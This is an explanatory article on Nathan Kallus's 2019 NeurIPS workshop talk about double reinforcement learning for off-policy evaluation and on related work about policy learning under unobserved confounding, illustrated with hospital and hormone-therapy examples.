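# Nathan Kallus's Talk at the NeurIPS 2019 Workshop on Safety and Robustness in Decision Making

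## What Kallus presented, and where

On 13 December 2019, Nathan Kallus, who works on operations research and machine learning at Cornell University, gave an invited talk titled *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon with Double Reinforcement Learning*. He spoke at a one-day workshop on safety and robustness in decision-making at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, held that year in Vancouver. Kallus addressed a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with series of decisions and the rewards they bring. The problem is how to evaluate a new way of making decisions using data produced by an older one. Such evaluations tend to become much less accurate as the number of successive decisions grows. Kallus presented mathematical limits on their accuracy and a method that reaches those limits.

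### The problem, in a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital has years of intensive care records. For each patient and each day, they contain the patient's condition (the state), the drug dose the doctor chose (the action) and a score for how the patient then fared (the reward). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The doctors' policy is unwritten but implicit in their choices. For example, they might have chosen the high dose for seven in ten patients with a certain combination of low blood pressure and failing kidneys. Because this policy produced the recorded data, it is called the behavior policy. A research team proposes a different treatment rule, the target policy, and the hospital wants to know how patients would fare under it before any doctor follows it.

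Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's average reward from data produced by the behavior policy. *Estimating Long-term Rewards by Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2021) puts the question informally: "How good is a given policy without actually running it?" *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) points out that medicine and education, unlike many fields, seldom allow one to simply run the policy, because nobody can simulate patients or pupils well enough and experiments on them are costly. Kallus wrote that paper, one of two behind the talk, with Masatoshi Uehara, also of Cornell.

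In its notation a policy is a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ over actions $a$ in a state $s$. The quantity to estimate is

$$\rho^{\pi^e} = (1-\gamma)\; E_{\pi^e}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at decision $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the weighted sum into a weighted average. The difficulty lies in the subscript. The average runs over patients whom doctors treat under the target policy $\pi^e$, and the hospital has no such patients, only those whom doctors treated under the behavior policy $\pi^b$.

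This is manageable with a single decision. If the new rule prescribes the high dose and the doctors chose it half the time, half the records show what the new rule would have done. Matching records become much rarer as the horizon, the number of decisions in a row, grows. If the rule and the doctors agree on half of all days, independently from day to day, one patient in 1,024 has a ten-day course of treatment that matches the rule throughout. Over thirty days, it is about one in a billion. A hospital with 10,000 records would have roughly ten matching patients in the ten-day case and almost certainly none in the thirty-day case. The curse of horizon is this exponential loss of overlap between the two policies' trajectories, the whole sequences of states, actions and rewards. Kallus and Uehara cite earlier work that identified it as a key limitation on reinforcement learning in medicine.

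Records can also mislead for a reason unrelated to their length. Doctors at the bedside may notice that a patient is frail, leave it out of the chart, and choose the low dose. Frail patients die more often whatever the dose, so the high dose looks better in the records than it is. Frailty is then an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the outcome. Kallus and Uehara note that their results apply to the causal question of what would happen if the hospital switched, provided that sequential ignorability holds, which roughly means that there is no unobserved confounder at any of the decisions.

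### The argument of the abstract

Kallus's abstract is mostly about distinguishing estimates that are poor because the method wastes data from those that are poor because the data do not contain the answer. He uses the efficiency bound, the smallest large-sample error that any well-behaved estimator can reach under stated assumptions. The theory is "semiparametric", meaning the assumptions leave most of the process (how patients respond to the drug, for instance) free to take almost any form. If the bound is too large for a useful estimate, a better method will not help, but if it is small and existing methods do not reach it, a better one is worth looking for. Kallus concluded that the curse of horizon is "a problem-dependent phenomenon rather than method-dependent", so its severity depends on the kind of decision process that generated the data.

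The most important kind is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In the hospital, this would mean that today's chart holds everything relevant to tomorrow, regardless of how the patient reached today's condition. Standard "doubly robust" estimators combine a prediction of outcomes with a reweighting of the records. Kallus claimed that, for finite horizons, these estimators are inefficient in Markov decision processes because they do not exploit the lack of memory, which makes their errors larger than necessary.

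The message for infinite horizons was more mixed. Some problems are intractable for every method, but others may be feasible if the process is also time-invariant and ergodic. Time-invariance means that a patient in a given state responds to a given dose in the same way on day 2 as on day 200. Ergodicity means that, in the long run, the proportion of time the process spends in each state becomes stable, regardless of where it began. Under these conditions, the hospital can pool individual days of treatment across patients and dates instead of searching for patients whose entire course matches the new rule. How often real care meets these conditions is an open question. The long management of a chronic illness probably comes closer than a week in intensive care, which ends in discharge or death.

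Double reinforcement learning, the method in the title, is an estimator that reaches the efficiency bound in both the finite and the infinite case. Kallus described it as the first to do so. He said efficiency matters in practice because a hospital that cannot experiment cannot collect new data under the new rule, so it cannot make up for information that an inefficient method fails to use.

The talk's abstract and the papers differ slightly in how strongly they state these results. The abstract calls existing estimators "in fact inefficient" in Markov decision processes, while the companion paper, *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020), says they "may fail to be efficient". The abstract is more cautious about infinite horizons, where it says only that evaluation "may be feasible", while the 2019 paper presents it as feasible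 in time-invariant processes even from a single long trajectory. The papers are the better guide because Kallus and Uehara attach conditions to each claim in them. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2022) is the published version of the infinite-horizon work, in *Operations Research*.

### The state of the record

No recording, slides or attendee's notes of the talk have been found. A recording may exist, because NeurIPS has a page for a video of the workshop's introduction (*Opening Remarks*, 2019), which suggests that someone filmed at least part of the day. *NeurIPS 2019 Notes* (Abel, 2019) is one attendee's long account of the conference, but it covers a workshop on meta-learning that Friday. The evidence for what Kallus presented is therefore the abstract and the two papers behind it, and what he said aloud, including any caveats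 or answers to questions, is unknown.

The closest substitute is *Statistical Efficiency in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a talk that Kallus gave on 3 December 2020 at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. Its abstract (Kallus, 2020) overlaps heavily with the earlier one but distinguishes three levels of difficulty more clearly: the curse is generally insurmountable without additional structure, may be overcome in Markovian settings, and weakens further in stationary ones. By then Kallus had added results on the policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust a policy to raise its value. It would be a mistake to attribute those results to the 2019 talk.

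The Vancouver talk is easy to confuse with Kallus's other work from the time, which covered unobserved confounding, partial identification (when even unlimited data can only narrow a quantity to a range) and auditing decisions for fairness. The 2019 abstract mentions none of these topics. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, by Kallus and Angela Zhou, addresses how to choose treatment policies when hidden factors may have distorted the records. Kallus gave a separate talk on that theme, *Learning to Personalize from Observational Data Under Unobserved Confounding* (2019), at the mathematics institute ICERM eleven months before the NeurIPS workshop.

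According to *Do the right thing*, a page by Santacatterina, Joachims and colleagues, Kallus also helped organize a separate workshop on machine learning and causal inference at the same conference, with Zhou and four others. One of those four, Thorsten Joachims of Cornell, also spoke at the safety workshop.

### The workshop and its sense of "safety"

Five researchers organized the safety workshop: Yinlam Chow of Google Research, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Facebook AI Research, Shie Mannor of the Technion, Marek Petrik of the University of New Hampshire and Yisong Yue of Caltech. They wrote on its website, NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making* (2019), that people increasingly interact with automated decision systems, so designers have a responsibility to make those systems interact safely with users and perform well despite noise, changes in the environment, and inaccurate or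 incomplete models of the world. They had in mind applications in autonomous driving, robotics, power systems, health care, recommendation systems and finance.

The organizers' call for papers, NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* (2019), lists Kallus's topic, "Counterfactual reasoning and off-policy evaluation", first among its research questions. Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened had someone acted differently, which is what the hospital needs to do with its old records. The call names six invited speakers, and Kallus is not among them. The final programme has nine talks, including Kallus's, so the organizers evidently added speakers later. Uehara seems to have taken part as well, since the workshop's page on the conference site, *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, lists Uehara among the many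 contributors to a session that began at 9:35 that morning.

The organizers also asked in their call how to learn a safe policy when one's model of the environment is uncertain, and they distinguished safety with respect to a baseline from safety with respect to undesirable situations. For the first kind, the hospital might require that patients do at least as well on average under the new rule as under the doctors' present habits. For the second, it might require that the rule never lead to a particular disaster, such as a dose that stops a patient's heart. A rule can meet either requirement and fail the other. It can improve the average while causing a few deaths that the old habits would have prevented, or it can avoid every known disaster and still leave patients worse off on average.

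The kind of off-policy evaluation Kallus presented is most relevant to the baseline requirement. It estimates the average reward of a policy, which the hospital can compare with the average its doctors already achieve. To learn about rare disasters from it, the hospital would have to include them in the reward, and would also need records with enough of them to support an estimate.

The remaining questions were about exploring an environment safely while learning from it, the relation between risk and robustness, and robustness itself, a word the organizers thought had acquired "too many different meanings". They also complained that existing robust methods often give up too much performance to prepare for the worst case. Safety at this workshop meant that decision systems should perform dependably under uncertainty without being too conservative. The call doesn't mention advanced AI systems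 escaping human control.

Other meetings that year defined safety more broadly. At ICLR, another machine learning conference, the organizers of a workshop on safe machine learning aimed to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). Their topics included reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and interruptibility, the ability of people to stop a system. The NeurIPS call includes neither topic, and most of its questions assume that good performance has already been defined. The programme was somewhat broader, since one of the nine talks dealt with learning from demonstrations when the demonstrator's reward is unknown. The organizers of another NeurIPS event also recognized that the term was ambiguous. In the conference's list of workshops,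 NeurIPS (2019), they described fairness, safety and ethics as overlapping but distinct concerns, and attributed misunderstandings between them to "linguistic slippage".

Kallus's research fits well within the workshop's meaning of "safety". The Stanford Data Science profile *Nathan Kallus* lists Kallus's interests as optimization under uncertainty, causal inference, sequential decision-making and algorithmic fairness, and Kallus's posts as associate professor at Cornell and research director at Netflix. Recent titles in ML Anthology's publication list, *Kallus, Nathan*, include work on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and on training language models. There is no known public statement by Kallus on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) or on catastrophic risk from AI. One may exist, and its absence would not be evidence of Kallus's view either way.

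## How the talk's method judges a policy from old data

### Importance sampling and its failure over long horizons

A standard way to judge a target policy from old data is importance sampling. Each record gets a weight equal to its density ratio, so records typical of the target policy count for more, and on average the weighted rewards equal those the target policy would earn. Computing the weight requires no knowledge of the environment. The probability of a record is the policy's probabilities for the actions multiplied by the environment's probabilities for the states and rewards. The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels. What remains, for a record up to step $t$, is

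$$\nu_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \eta(s_k,a_k), \qquad \eta(s,a)=\frac{\pi^e(a\mid s)}{\pi^b(a\mid s)}.$$

Suppose there are two actions, the behavior policy tosses a fair coin to choose between them at every step, and the target policy always takes the first. The weight doubles each time the coin picks the first action and drops to zero if it ever picks the second. A 20-step record has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching the target policy, and a record that matches has a weight of 1,048,576. The average weight is 1, so the method is unbiased. But an analyst with 100 records would almost always get an estimate of zero, and about once in 10,500 attempts would get one that is far too large.

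*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem by analogy with the "curse of dimensionality" in dynamic programming. The usual remedies are to weight each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, or to divide by the sum of the weights. Both can reduce the variance, but in general it still grows exponentially with the horizon.

Their alternative was to weight states instead of histories. They illustrated it with states arranged in a circle, where one action moves clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The behavior policy mostly moves in one direction, and the target policy swaps the probabilities of the two actions. Long trajectories under the two policies are very different, but both policies visit every state equally often in the long run. Each reward is therefore weighted only by the ratio $\eta$ for the action taken at that step. When the policies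 visit states at different rates, the weight also includes the stationary density ratio $w(s)$, the share of time the target policy spends in state $s$ divided by the share of the data in that state.

Nobody has observed the target policy's visits, so $w$ has to be inferred from a balance condition. If $w$ is right, the reweighted transitions into each state add up to the weight on that state, with an adjustment for new starts when later rewards are discounted. Liu and colleagues fit a second function, often called a critic, to find the largest violation of this condition, and choose the $w$ that keeps that violation small.

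### How accurate any method can be

This left open how well the best possible method could do. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, answered this with efficiency bounds. With a bound of $EB$ and a large number $n$ of independent observations, the mean squared error of a regular estimator cannot fall below about $EB/n$. An estimator is regular if its large-sample behavior does not change when the true process shifts by an amount too small for the data to reveal. The bound depends on which shifts the assumptions allow. An estimator that must also work for processes with memory is subject to the larger bound for such processes, even if the actual process has no memory.

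Kallus and Uehara first posted the paper in September 2019, three months before the talk, and later revised it. The theorem numbers here are from the final preprint and differ from those in the journal version. The final preprint cites work from 2020 and 2021, so some of its material is later than the talk. Their companion paper, *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, appeared in August 2019 and deals with a fixed, finite number of decisions.

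The infinite-horizon paper compares three models: a history-dependent model, in which rewards and transitions may depend on everything that has happened so far; a time-varying Markov model, whose rules may differ from step to step; and a time-invariant Markov model. For the history-dependent model, the bound (Theorem 1) is

$$EB_1=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2t}\,E\big[\nu_t^2\,\sigma_t^2\big],$$

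where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance, given the past, of the reward at step $t$ plus the discounted value of what follows. For the time-varying Markov model (Theorem 2), the marginal ratio $\mu_t$ replaces $\nu_t$. It measures how much likelier the state and action at step $t$ are under the target policy, however the process got there. For the time-invariant model (Theorem 4), the bound is

$$EB_3=E\big[w(s)^2\,\eta(s,a)^2\,\big(r+\gamma v(s')-q(s,a)\big)^2\big],$$

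where $s'$ is the next state, $q(s,a)$ is the q-function (the expected total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards) and $v(s)$ is its average over the target policy's actions.

The coin example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose there is a single state, a reward variance of 1, a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, and data from 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps each.

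| Model | Density ratio in the bound | What reduces the error | Smallest root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | whole history, $\nu_t$ | more trajectories, if the bound is finite | bound is infinite |
| Markov, time-varying | state and action at step $t$, $\mu_t$ | more trajectories | about 0.032 |
| Markov, time-invariant | long-run visits, $w\eta$ | more transitions | about 0.0045 |

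In the history-dependent model, the average of $\nu_t^2$ doubles with every step while the squared discount is multiplied by 0.81. Since 2 × 0.81 exceeds 1, the sum diverges. The data still contain some information, but no well-behaved estimator has an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of trajectories. An analyst could ignore every step after the tenth, but those steps carry 35% of the discounted weight, and the estimate for the remaining steps would still have an error of about 0.2. The bound would be finite if the behavior policy took the first action more than 81% of the time. Kallus and Uehara describe this kind of threshold as a phase transition, with evaluation over an infinite horizon feasible when the two policies are similar enough relative to the discount and infeasible for some processes otherwise.

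Under the time-varying Markov model, earlier coin tosses no longer matter. At each step, about 50 of the 100 trajectories contain the first action, and their average reward has a variance of 1/50. The reward at step $t$ has weight 0.1 × 0.9^t, and the squares of these weights sum to about 0.053, which gives a variance of 0.00105 and an error of 0.032. Longer trajectories barely reduce this error. The rules at step 500 may differ from those at step 3, so late data contain no information about early rewards, and the discount gives late rewards almost no weight.

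If the rules never change, all 50,000 or so steps with the first action are draws from one distribution. Their average has a variance of 1/50,000 and a standard error of 0.0045. Matching that error under the time-varying model would require about 5,300 trajectories instead of 100.

An estimator does not get this gain if only part of the calculation assumes time-invariance. Kallus and Uehara note that many analysts fit one q-function for all steps and plug it into a standard doubly robust estimator. The variance of that estimator shrinks only with the number of trajectories, even with the true q-function and the true density ratios. Knowing the behavior policy exactly does not lower any of the three bounds.

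### Building the estimator

For the time-invariant model, double reinforcement learning starts with an estimate $\hat q$ of the q-function. The analyst averages $\hat q$ over the target policy's actions to get $\hat v$, then averages $\hat v$ over starting states and multiplies by $1-\gamma$. This gives a first estimate of the target policy's average reward, but any error in $\hat q$ directly affects it.

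The recorded transitions provide a check. If $\hat q$ is right, the value it assigns to a state and action should on average equal the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. The one-step error is the difference, $r+\gamma \hat v(s')-\hat q(s,a)$. Because the behavior policy determined which states and actions appear in the data, the analyst reweights these errors with an estimate $\hat w$ of the stationary density ratio and adds their average to the prediction:

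$$\hat\rho=(1-\gamma)\,E[\hat v(s_0)]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(s_i)\,\eta(s_i,a_i)\big(r_i+\gamma\hat v(s_i')-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big).$$

This estimate converges to the right answer if either ingredient does, a property known as double robustness (Theorem 9). When $\hat q$ is right, the one-step errors average zero for every state and action, so wrong weights do no harm. When $\hat w$ is right, the correction equals the average error along the target policy's own trajectories, and the predicted values cancel from one step to the next:

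$$(1-\gamma)\,E_{\pi^e}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\hat v(s_{t+1})-\hat v(s_t)\big)\Big]=\rho^{\pi^e}-(1-\gamma)\,E[\hat v(s_0)].$$

Adding the original prediction leaves the true value $\rho^{\pi^e}$, however bad the prediction was.

In the coin example, let the first action's average reward be 1, so that its correct q-value is 10. Suppose the analyst estimates the q-value as 4 but correctly sets $\hat w$ to 1. The prediction is then 0.4, the average one-step error is 1 + 3.6 − 4 = 0.6, and the two add up to the correct value of 1. If the analyst has the q-value right but sets $\hat w$ to 1.5, the prediction is 1 and the correction averages zero. With both mistakes, the estimate averages 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. The excess of 0.3 is the error in the ratio (0.5) times the error in the prediction (0.6), so halving both errors would cut the excess to a quarter of its size.

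Because the errors in $\hat w$ and $\hat q$ are multiplied together, both can be estimated with flexible methods such as neural networks, which often converge more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for a simple average. If each error shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and becomes negligible beside the ordinary sampling error. Estimators that use only $\hat q$ or only $\hat w$ lack this protection.

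Cross-fitting deals with overfitting. A flexible model partly fits the noise in its training data, so its errors on those data are too small, and so is the correction computed from them. Cross-fitting splits the trajectories into two halves, fits $\hat w$ and $\hat q$ on one half, computes the correction on the other, and then swaps the two. With a single long trajectory, Kallus and Uehara use four blocks of time and pair each block with estimates from a non-adjacent one. Without cross-fitting, their theorems require additional limits on how complex the fitted functions can be.

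In large samples, the estimator reaches the same bound with transitions from a trajectory as with independent transitions (Theorems 12 and 13). Successive transitions depend on each other, which would normally make 1,000 steps less informative than 1,000 independent observations. But with the true q-function, the one-step error averages zero whatever happened earlier, so errors at different times are uncorrelated. The spread of the individual terms also gives a confidence interval, which is about ±0.009 at the 95% level in the coin example.

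### The experiments

Kallus and Uehara tested the method in two simulated environments. In Taxi, a small grid world with passengers to pick up and drop off, the target policy came from 1,000 iterations of a learning algorithm. The behavior policy mixed the target policy with the policy after 150 iterations, with a weight on the target of 0.2 or 0.6 in the main results and 0.4 or 0.8 in an appendix. The data were one trajectory of 50,000 to 400,000 steps, the discount factor was 0.98, and they repeated each test 200 times. To test double robustness, they either left $\hat q$ and $\hat w$ intact or corrupted one of them with random noise of mean 1 and variance 1.

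At 400,000 steps, double reinforcement learning had the lowest mean squared error in every setting. The prediction-only method did about as well with a correct q-function but much worse with an incorrect one. Weighting by $\hat w$ alone was competitive only with a correct ratio and good overlap, though it was then better on shorter trajectories. Ordinary importance sampling and the standard doubly robust estimator had much larger errors throughout. The paper shows the errors in graphs, not in a table.

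CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, is harder because its state has four continuous quantities. Kallus and Uehara trained a neural network to play it, then derived policies from it whose randomness depended on a "temperature" setting. The behavior policy had a temperature of 1.0, and the target policies had temperatures of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Each dataset contained 50 to 400 trajectories of 1,000 steps, with 40 repetitions, and small neural networks estimated both ingredients. Double reinforcement learning again did best, except at temperature 0.7 with 200 trajectories, where the prediction-only method beat it. DualDICE, a rival method based on density ratios, did badly throughout. Kallus may not have shown this experiment in Vancouver, since it borrows settings from a 2020 paper.

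These results support the theory about the estimator but are weak evidence of how it would perform on real records. Both simulators are Markov and time-invariant by construction, and even the smallest dataset had 50,000 transitions.

### What has to be true of the data

The method requires a milder form of overlap than importance sampling does. Any state and action that the target policy reaches must occur in the data, and $w$ must stay below some fixed limit. For long trajectories, distant parts of a trajectory must also be nearly independent, a condition called mixing. Mixing fails if the process can get stuck, as in CartPole, where the final state repeats after the pole falls. The estimator should still converge as the number of trajectories grows, but Kallus and Uehara could not say how quickly the error falls as the trajectories get longer.

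The requirement that the state be described correctly is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose that in the coin example the first action gives an average reward of 1 when it follows the second action, but 0 when it follows itself. The target policy then gets no reward from the second step on. In the data, the first action follows the second action half the time, so an analyst who leaves the previous action out of the state would get an estimate of about 0.5, with a confidence interval of only about ±0.01. More data would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

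Adding the previous action to the state solves that problem, but each added action makes the target policy's states rarer in the data. If the state had to include the last 20 actions, with a random history at the start, Theorem 4 would give an error of about 0.64 instead of 0.0045. The curse of horizon returns as the state approaches a full history, so the method avoids it only when a short summary of the past is enough.

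Time-invariance can also fail unnoticed. If rewards drift over the years, pooling all the transitions averages over periods that may not resemble the one in which someone will use the policy. Interpreting the result causally also requires that no unobserved confounder influenced the actions.

### What later work has relaxed

Recent extensions have mostly addressed overlap and the estimation of the q-function and density ratio. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues, including Kallus, 2025; first titled "Automatic Double Reinforcement Learning") studies how to estimate long-term effects from short randomized experiments. Randomization guarantees that both actions occur, but the experiment may not reach the states that months of continued treatment would lead to, and density ratios can then become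 huge. The paper restricts the form of the q-function, which can reduce the dependence on overlap and lower the error when the restriction is correct. Earlier work obtained similar gains by assuming that both rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

If the restriction is wrong, the estimator still converges to the value implied by the best-fitting q-function of the permitted form. The gap between that value and the policy's true value is again a product of two approximation errors, so it is small if either error is small. An analyst who uses the method still accepts possible bias in return for stability.

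*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) estimates the density ratio without a critic. Methods in the tradition of Liu and colleagues need a critic flexible enough to detect every relevant violation of the balance condition, which is hard to verify. The new method starts from a guess at the ratio, works out where the weighted data would go after one more step under the target policy, mixes in the starting distribution, fits a new ratio to the result, and repeats. With exact calculations, each round multiplies the distance from the true ratio (measured by relative entropy) by at most the discount, so at a discount of 0.9, about 22 rounds are enough to remove nine-tenths of it. The main remaining requirement on the fitted functions is that some function in the chosen class comes close to the true ratio.

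Van der Laan and Kallus also give a version for data that do not cover everything the target policy does. It counts reward only until the target policy first reaches a state-action pair missing from the data. If rewards are never negative, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value, and the share of the policy's discounted activity before that point indicates how much of that activity the data cover. Both papers still assume that the process is Markov and time-invariant, so an analyst has to justify the choice of state on other grounds.

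## When the data leave out a cause or a group

### What more data cannot settle

Double reinforcement learning can estimate the effect of switching policies only if sequential ignorability holds. This condition requires that, at every decision, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how those patients would have fared under each possible action. Kallus and Uehara assume the condition holds. In other papers, Kallus studied what to do when it fails.

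The difficulty arises even with a single decision. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with identical charts. Doctors treated 500 of them, and 250 of those (50%) had a bad outcome, compared with 400 (80%) of the 500 untreated patients. Treating everyone, rather than no one, appears to cut the rate of bad outcomes by 30 percentage points.

The same records could come from a hospital where the treatment does nothing. Perhaps 650 of the patients are frail and do badly whatever the doctors do, while the other 350 are hardy and always recover. The doctors can see who is frail, and they treat 250 frail patients and 250 hardy ones. Half of the treated patients and 80% of the untreated then do badly, as in the records.

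With a million patients instead of 1,000, the analyst would know the two percentages more precisely but still could not tell the hospitals apart. No test on the records can distinguish them, because the records never contain a patient's outcome under the action the doctor did not take.

The records narrow the treatment's effect to a range. Compared with treating no one, treating everyone would cut bad outcomes by 65 points if every unseen outcome were as favorable to the treatment as possible, and raise them by 35 points if every one were as unfavorable as possible. The effect is therefore only partially identified, and because the range includes zero, an analyst who wants a firmer conclusion has to assume something about how strong the hidden confounding is.

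### Improving on a baseline despite hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou posted *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* in May 2018 and revised it in November 2019, a month before the talk. They limit the confounding with the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced. It compares two probabilities of treatment. One, $\tilde e(x)$, is the share of patients with chart $x$ whom the doctors treated, which anyone can estimate from the records. The other, $e(x,u)$, also depends on an unrecorded factor $u$, and nobody can estimate it. The model assumes that their odds differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

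$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{\tilde e(x)\,/\,(1-\tilde e(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

A $\Gamma$ of 1 means no hidden confounding. At $\Gamma=2$, unrecorded factors can at most double or halve the odds of treatment, so a patient with a 50% chance of treatment based on their chart had a true chance between 33% and 67%.

Importance sampling weights each patient by one over the probability of the action the doctor took. If the chart suggests a weight of $\tilde W$, the model confines the correct weight $W$ to

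$$1+\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}(\tilde W-1)\;\le\; W\;\le\; 1+\Gamma(\tilde W-1).$$

Kallus and Zhou then compare each candidate policy with a baseline, usually the current standard of care. The candidate's regret is how much worse it does than the baseline, so negative regret is an improvement. For each candidate, their algorithm finds the permitted weights that make its regret as large as possible. To do this quickly, it sorts the patients within each treatment group by how much they count against the candidate, gives everyone above some cutoff the largest permitted weight and everyone below it the smallest, and searches for the cutoff that produces the most regret. It then adjusts the policy to reduce this worst-case regret and repeats the process.

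Every chart weight in the hospital's records is 2, and at $\Gamma=2$ the permitted weights run from 1.5 to 3. The baseline here is to treat no one. In the worst case for treating everyone, treated patients who did badly get a weight of 3 and those who did well get 1.5, which raises the treated group's rate of bad outcomes from 50% to 750/1,125, or two thirds. For untreated patients the weights are reversed, which lowers their rate from 80% to 600/900, also two thirds, so the apparent gain of 30 points shrinks to zero.

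The method guarantees that, with high probability, the chosen policy's true regret is no larger than its estimated worst-case regret plus an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of patients. If the baseline is among the candidates, the estimated worst-case regret is never above zero, because the algorithm can always choose the baseline. The policy then does no worse than the baseline, apart from the shrinking error, and Kallus and Zhou call such a policy safe. The guarantee also requires bounded outcomes, a real chance of each action for every kind of patient, and a set of candidate policies that is not too flexible.

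The guarantee holds only if $\Gamma$ is large enough, and the data cannot show whether it is. In the case where the treatment does nothing, doctors treated 250 of the 350 hardy patients, so a hardy patient's odds of treatment were 2.5 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 overall, and the true $\Gamma$ is 2.5. An analyst who set $\Gamma$ at 1.5 would report a worst-case gain of about 13 points from a useless treatment, and a larger sample would only make this wrong result look more certain.

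Kallus and Zhou suggest setting $\Gamma$ by leaving out each variable the hospital recorded in turn, measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and asking whether any unrecorded factor could matter as much. This makes the choice easier to discuss, but it still depends on a judgment about factors nobody measured. They also offer a less cautious version that limits the total distortion of the weights, for cases where hidden factors affect only a minority of patients.

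### The hormone-therapy study

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on a famous failure of observational evidence. Doctors had increasingly prescribed hormone replacement therapy to prevent heart disease after menopause, partly because women who took it had less heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, ran an observational study and a randomized trial in parallel. The observational study suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. Researchers stopped the hormone treatment in the trial early because the disease was dangerously more common among the women receiving it. One likely explanation for the difference is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better.

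The parallel design let Kallus and Zhou learn policies from confounded data and check them against a trial. They learned the policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and checked them on 13,594 in the trial, where each woman had a 50% chance of treatment. Their outcome was systolic blood pressure rather than heart disease. For treated women, they subtracted an artificial bonus of 0.5 to 1.5 points to represent the therapy's other benefits. The baseline policy was to treat no one.

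The results depended on the bonus. When it was small and treatment was bad for nearly everyone, the standard policies, which assumed no hidden confounding, did harm, while the robust method avoided harm by staying with the baseline. With a bonus of about 0.7 to 1 point, the standard policies still did worse than treating no one, and the robust method improved on the baseline for moderate values of $\Gamma$, mostly by treating younger women. When the bonus was larger and treatment helped almost everyone, the standard policies did better because the robust method treated too few people.

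Leaving out recorded variables other than strong predictors such as age changed the odds of treatment by factors of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Kallus and Zhou therefore considered how each policy would perform if the true $\Gamma$ were as high as 1.2. A policy learned with $\Gamma=1.05$ could do considerable harm at that level, while one learned with $\Gamma=1.14$ remained safe and lost little if the confounding was weaker.

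The study is good evidence that ignoring confounding can make a learned policy harmful. It is weaker evidence that the method would find real improvements, since these appeared only for a middle range of an invented bonus. The trial also included few younger women, the group the robust policies tended to treat. A $\Gamma$ of 1.2 allows for only mild confounding, where a 50% chance of treatment could have been anything from 45% to 55%.

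### Tighter bounds

Later work has made the worst case less pessimistic. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, call Kallus and Zhou's bound loose and derive a formula for the sharp bound, the tightest that the data and the chosen $\Gamma$ allow. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, also derive sharp bounds, but say in an appendix that Kallus and Zhou's bound was already sharp for regret. The hospital example supports Jin and colleagues' claim that it is loose.

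Because the doctors treated exactly half the patients, the correct weights must average 2 in each group. The worst-case weights above average 2.25 among the treated and 1.8 among the untreated. Kallus and Zhou's formula corrects for this by dividing by the total weight, but this shrinks the smallest weight among the treated from 1.5 to 1.33, which is below the minimum for $\Gamma=2$. If the analyst keeps the weights within their limits and makes them average 2, the treated group's rate of bad outcomes can rise only to 62.5% and the untreated group's can fall only to 70%, so the worst case is a gain of 7.5 percentage points.

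| Γ | True chance of treatment | Worst-case gain, rescaled weights | Worst-case gain, sharp bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 12.7 points | 16.7 points |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0 | 7.5 points |
| 2.5 | 29% to 71% | loss of 9.9 points | 0 |

The sharp bound reaches zero at $\Gamma = 2.5$, the value for the hospital where the treatment has no effect. A looser bound leads the analyst to reject some policies that the data support.

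The new methods also make better use of the data. Kallus and Zhou's approach needs estimates of the treatment probabilities that converge at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, which usually requires knowing the right statistical formula for them. Both new methods add a correction term similar to the one in double reinforcement learning, so Jin and colleagues can use flexible machine learning methods that converge more slowly. Kallus and Zhou had listed such a variant as future work.

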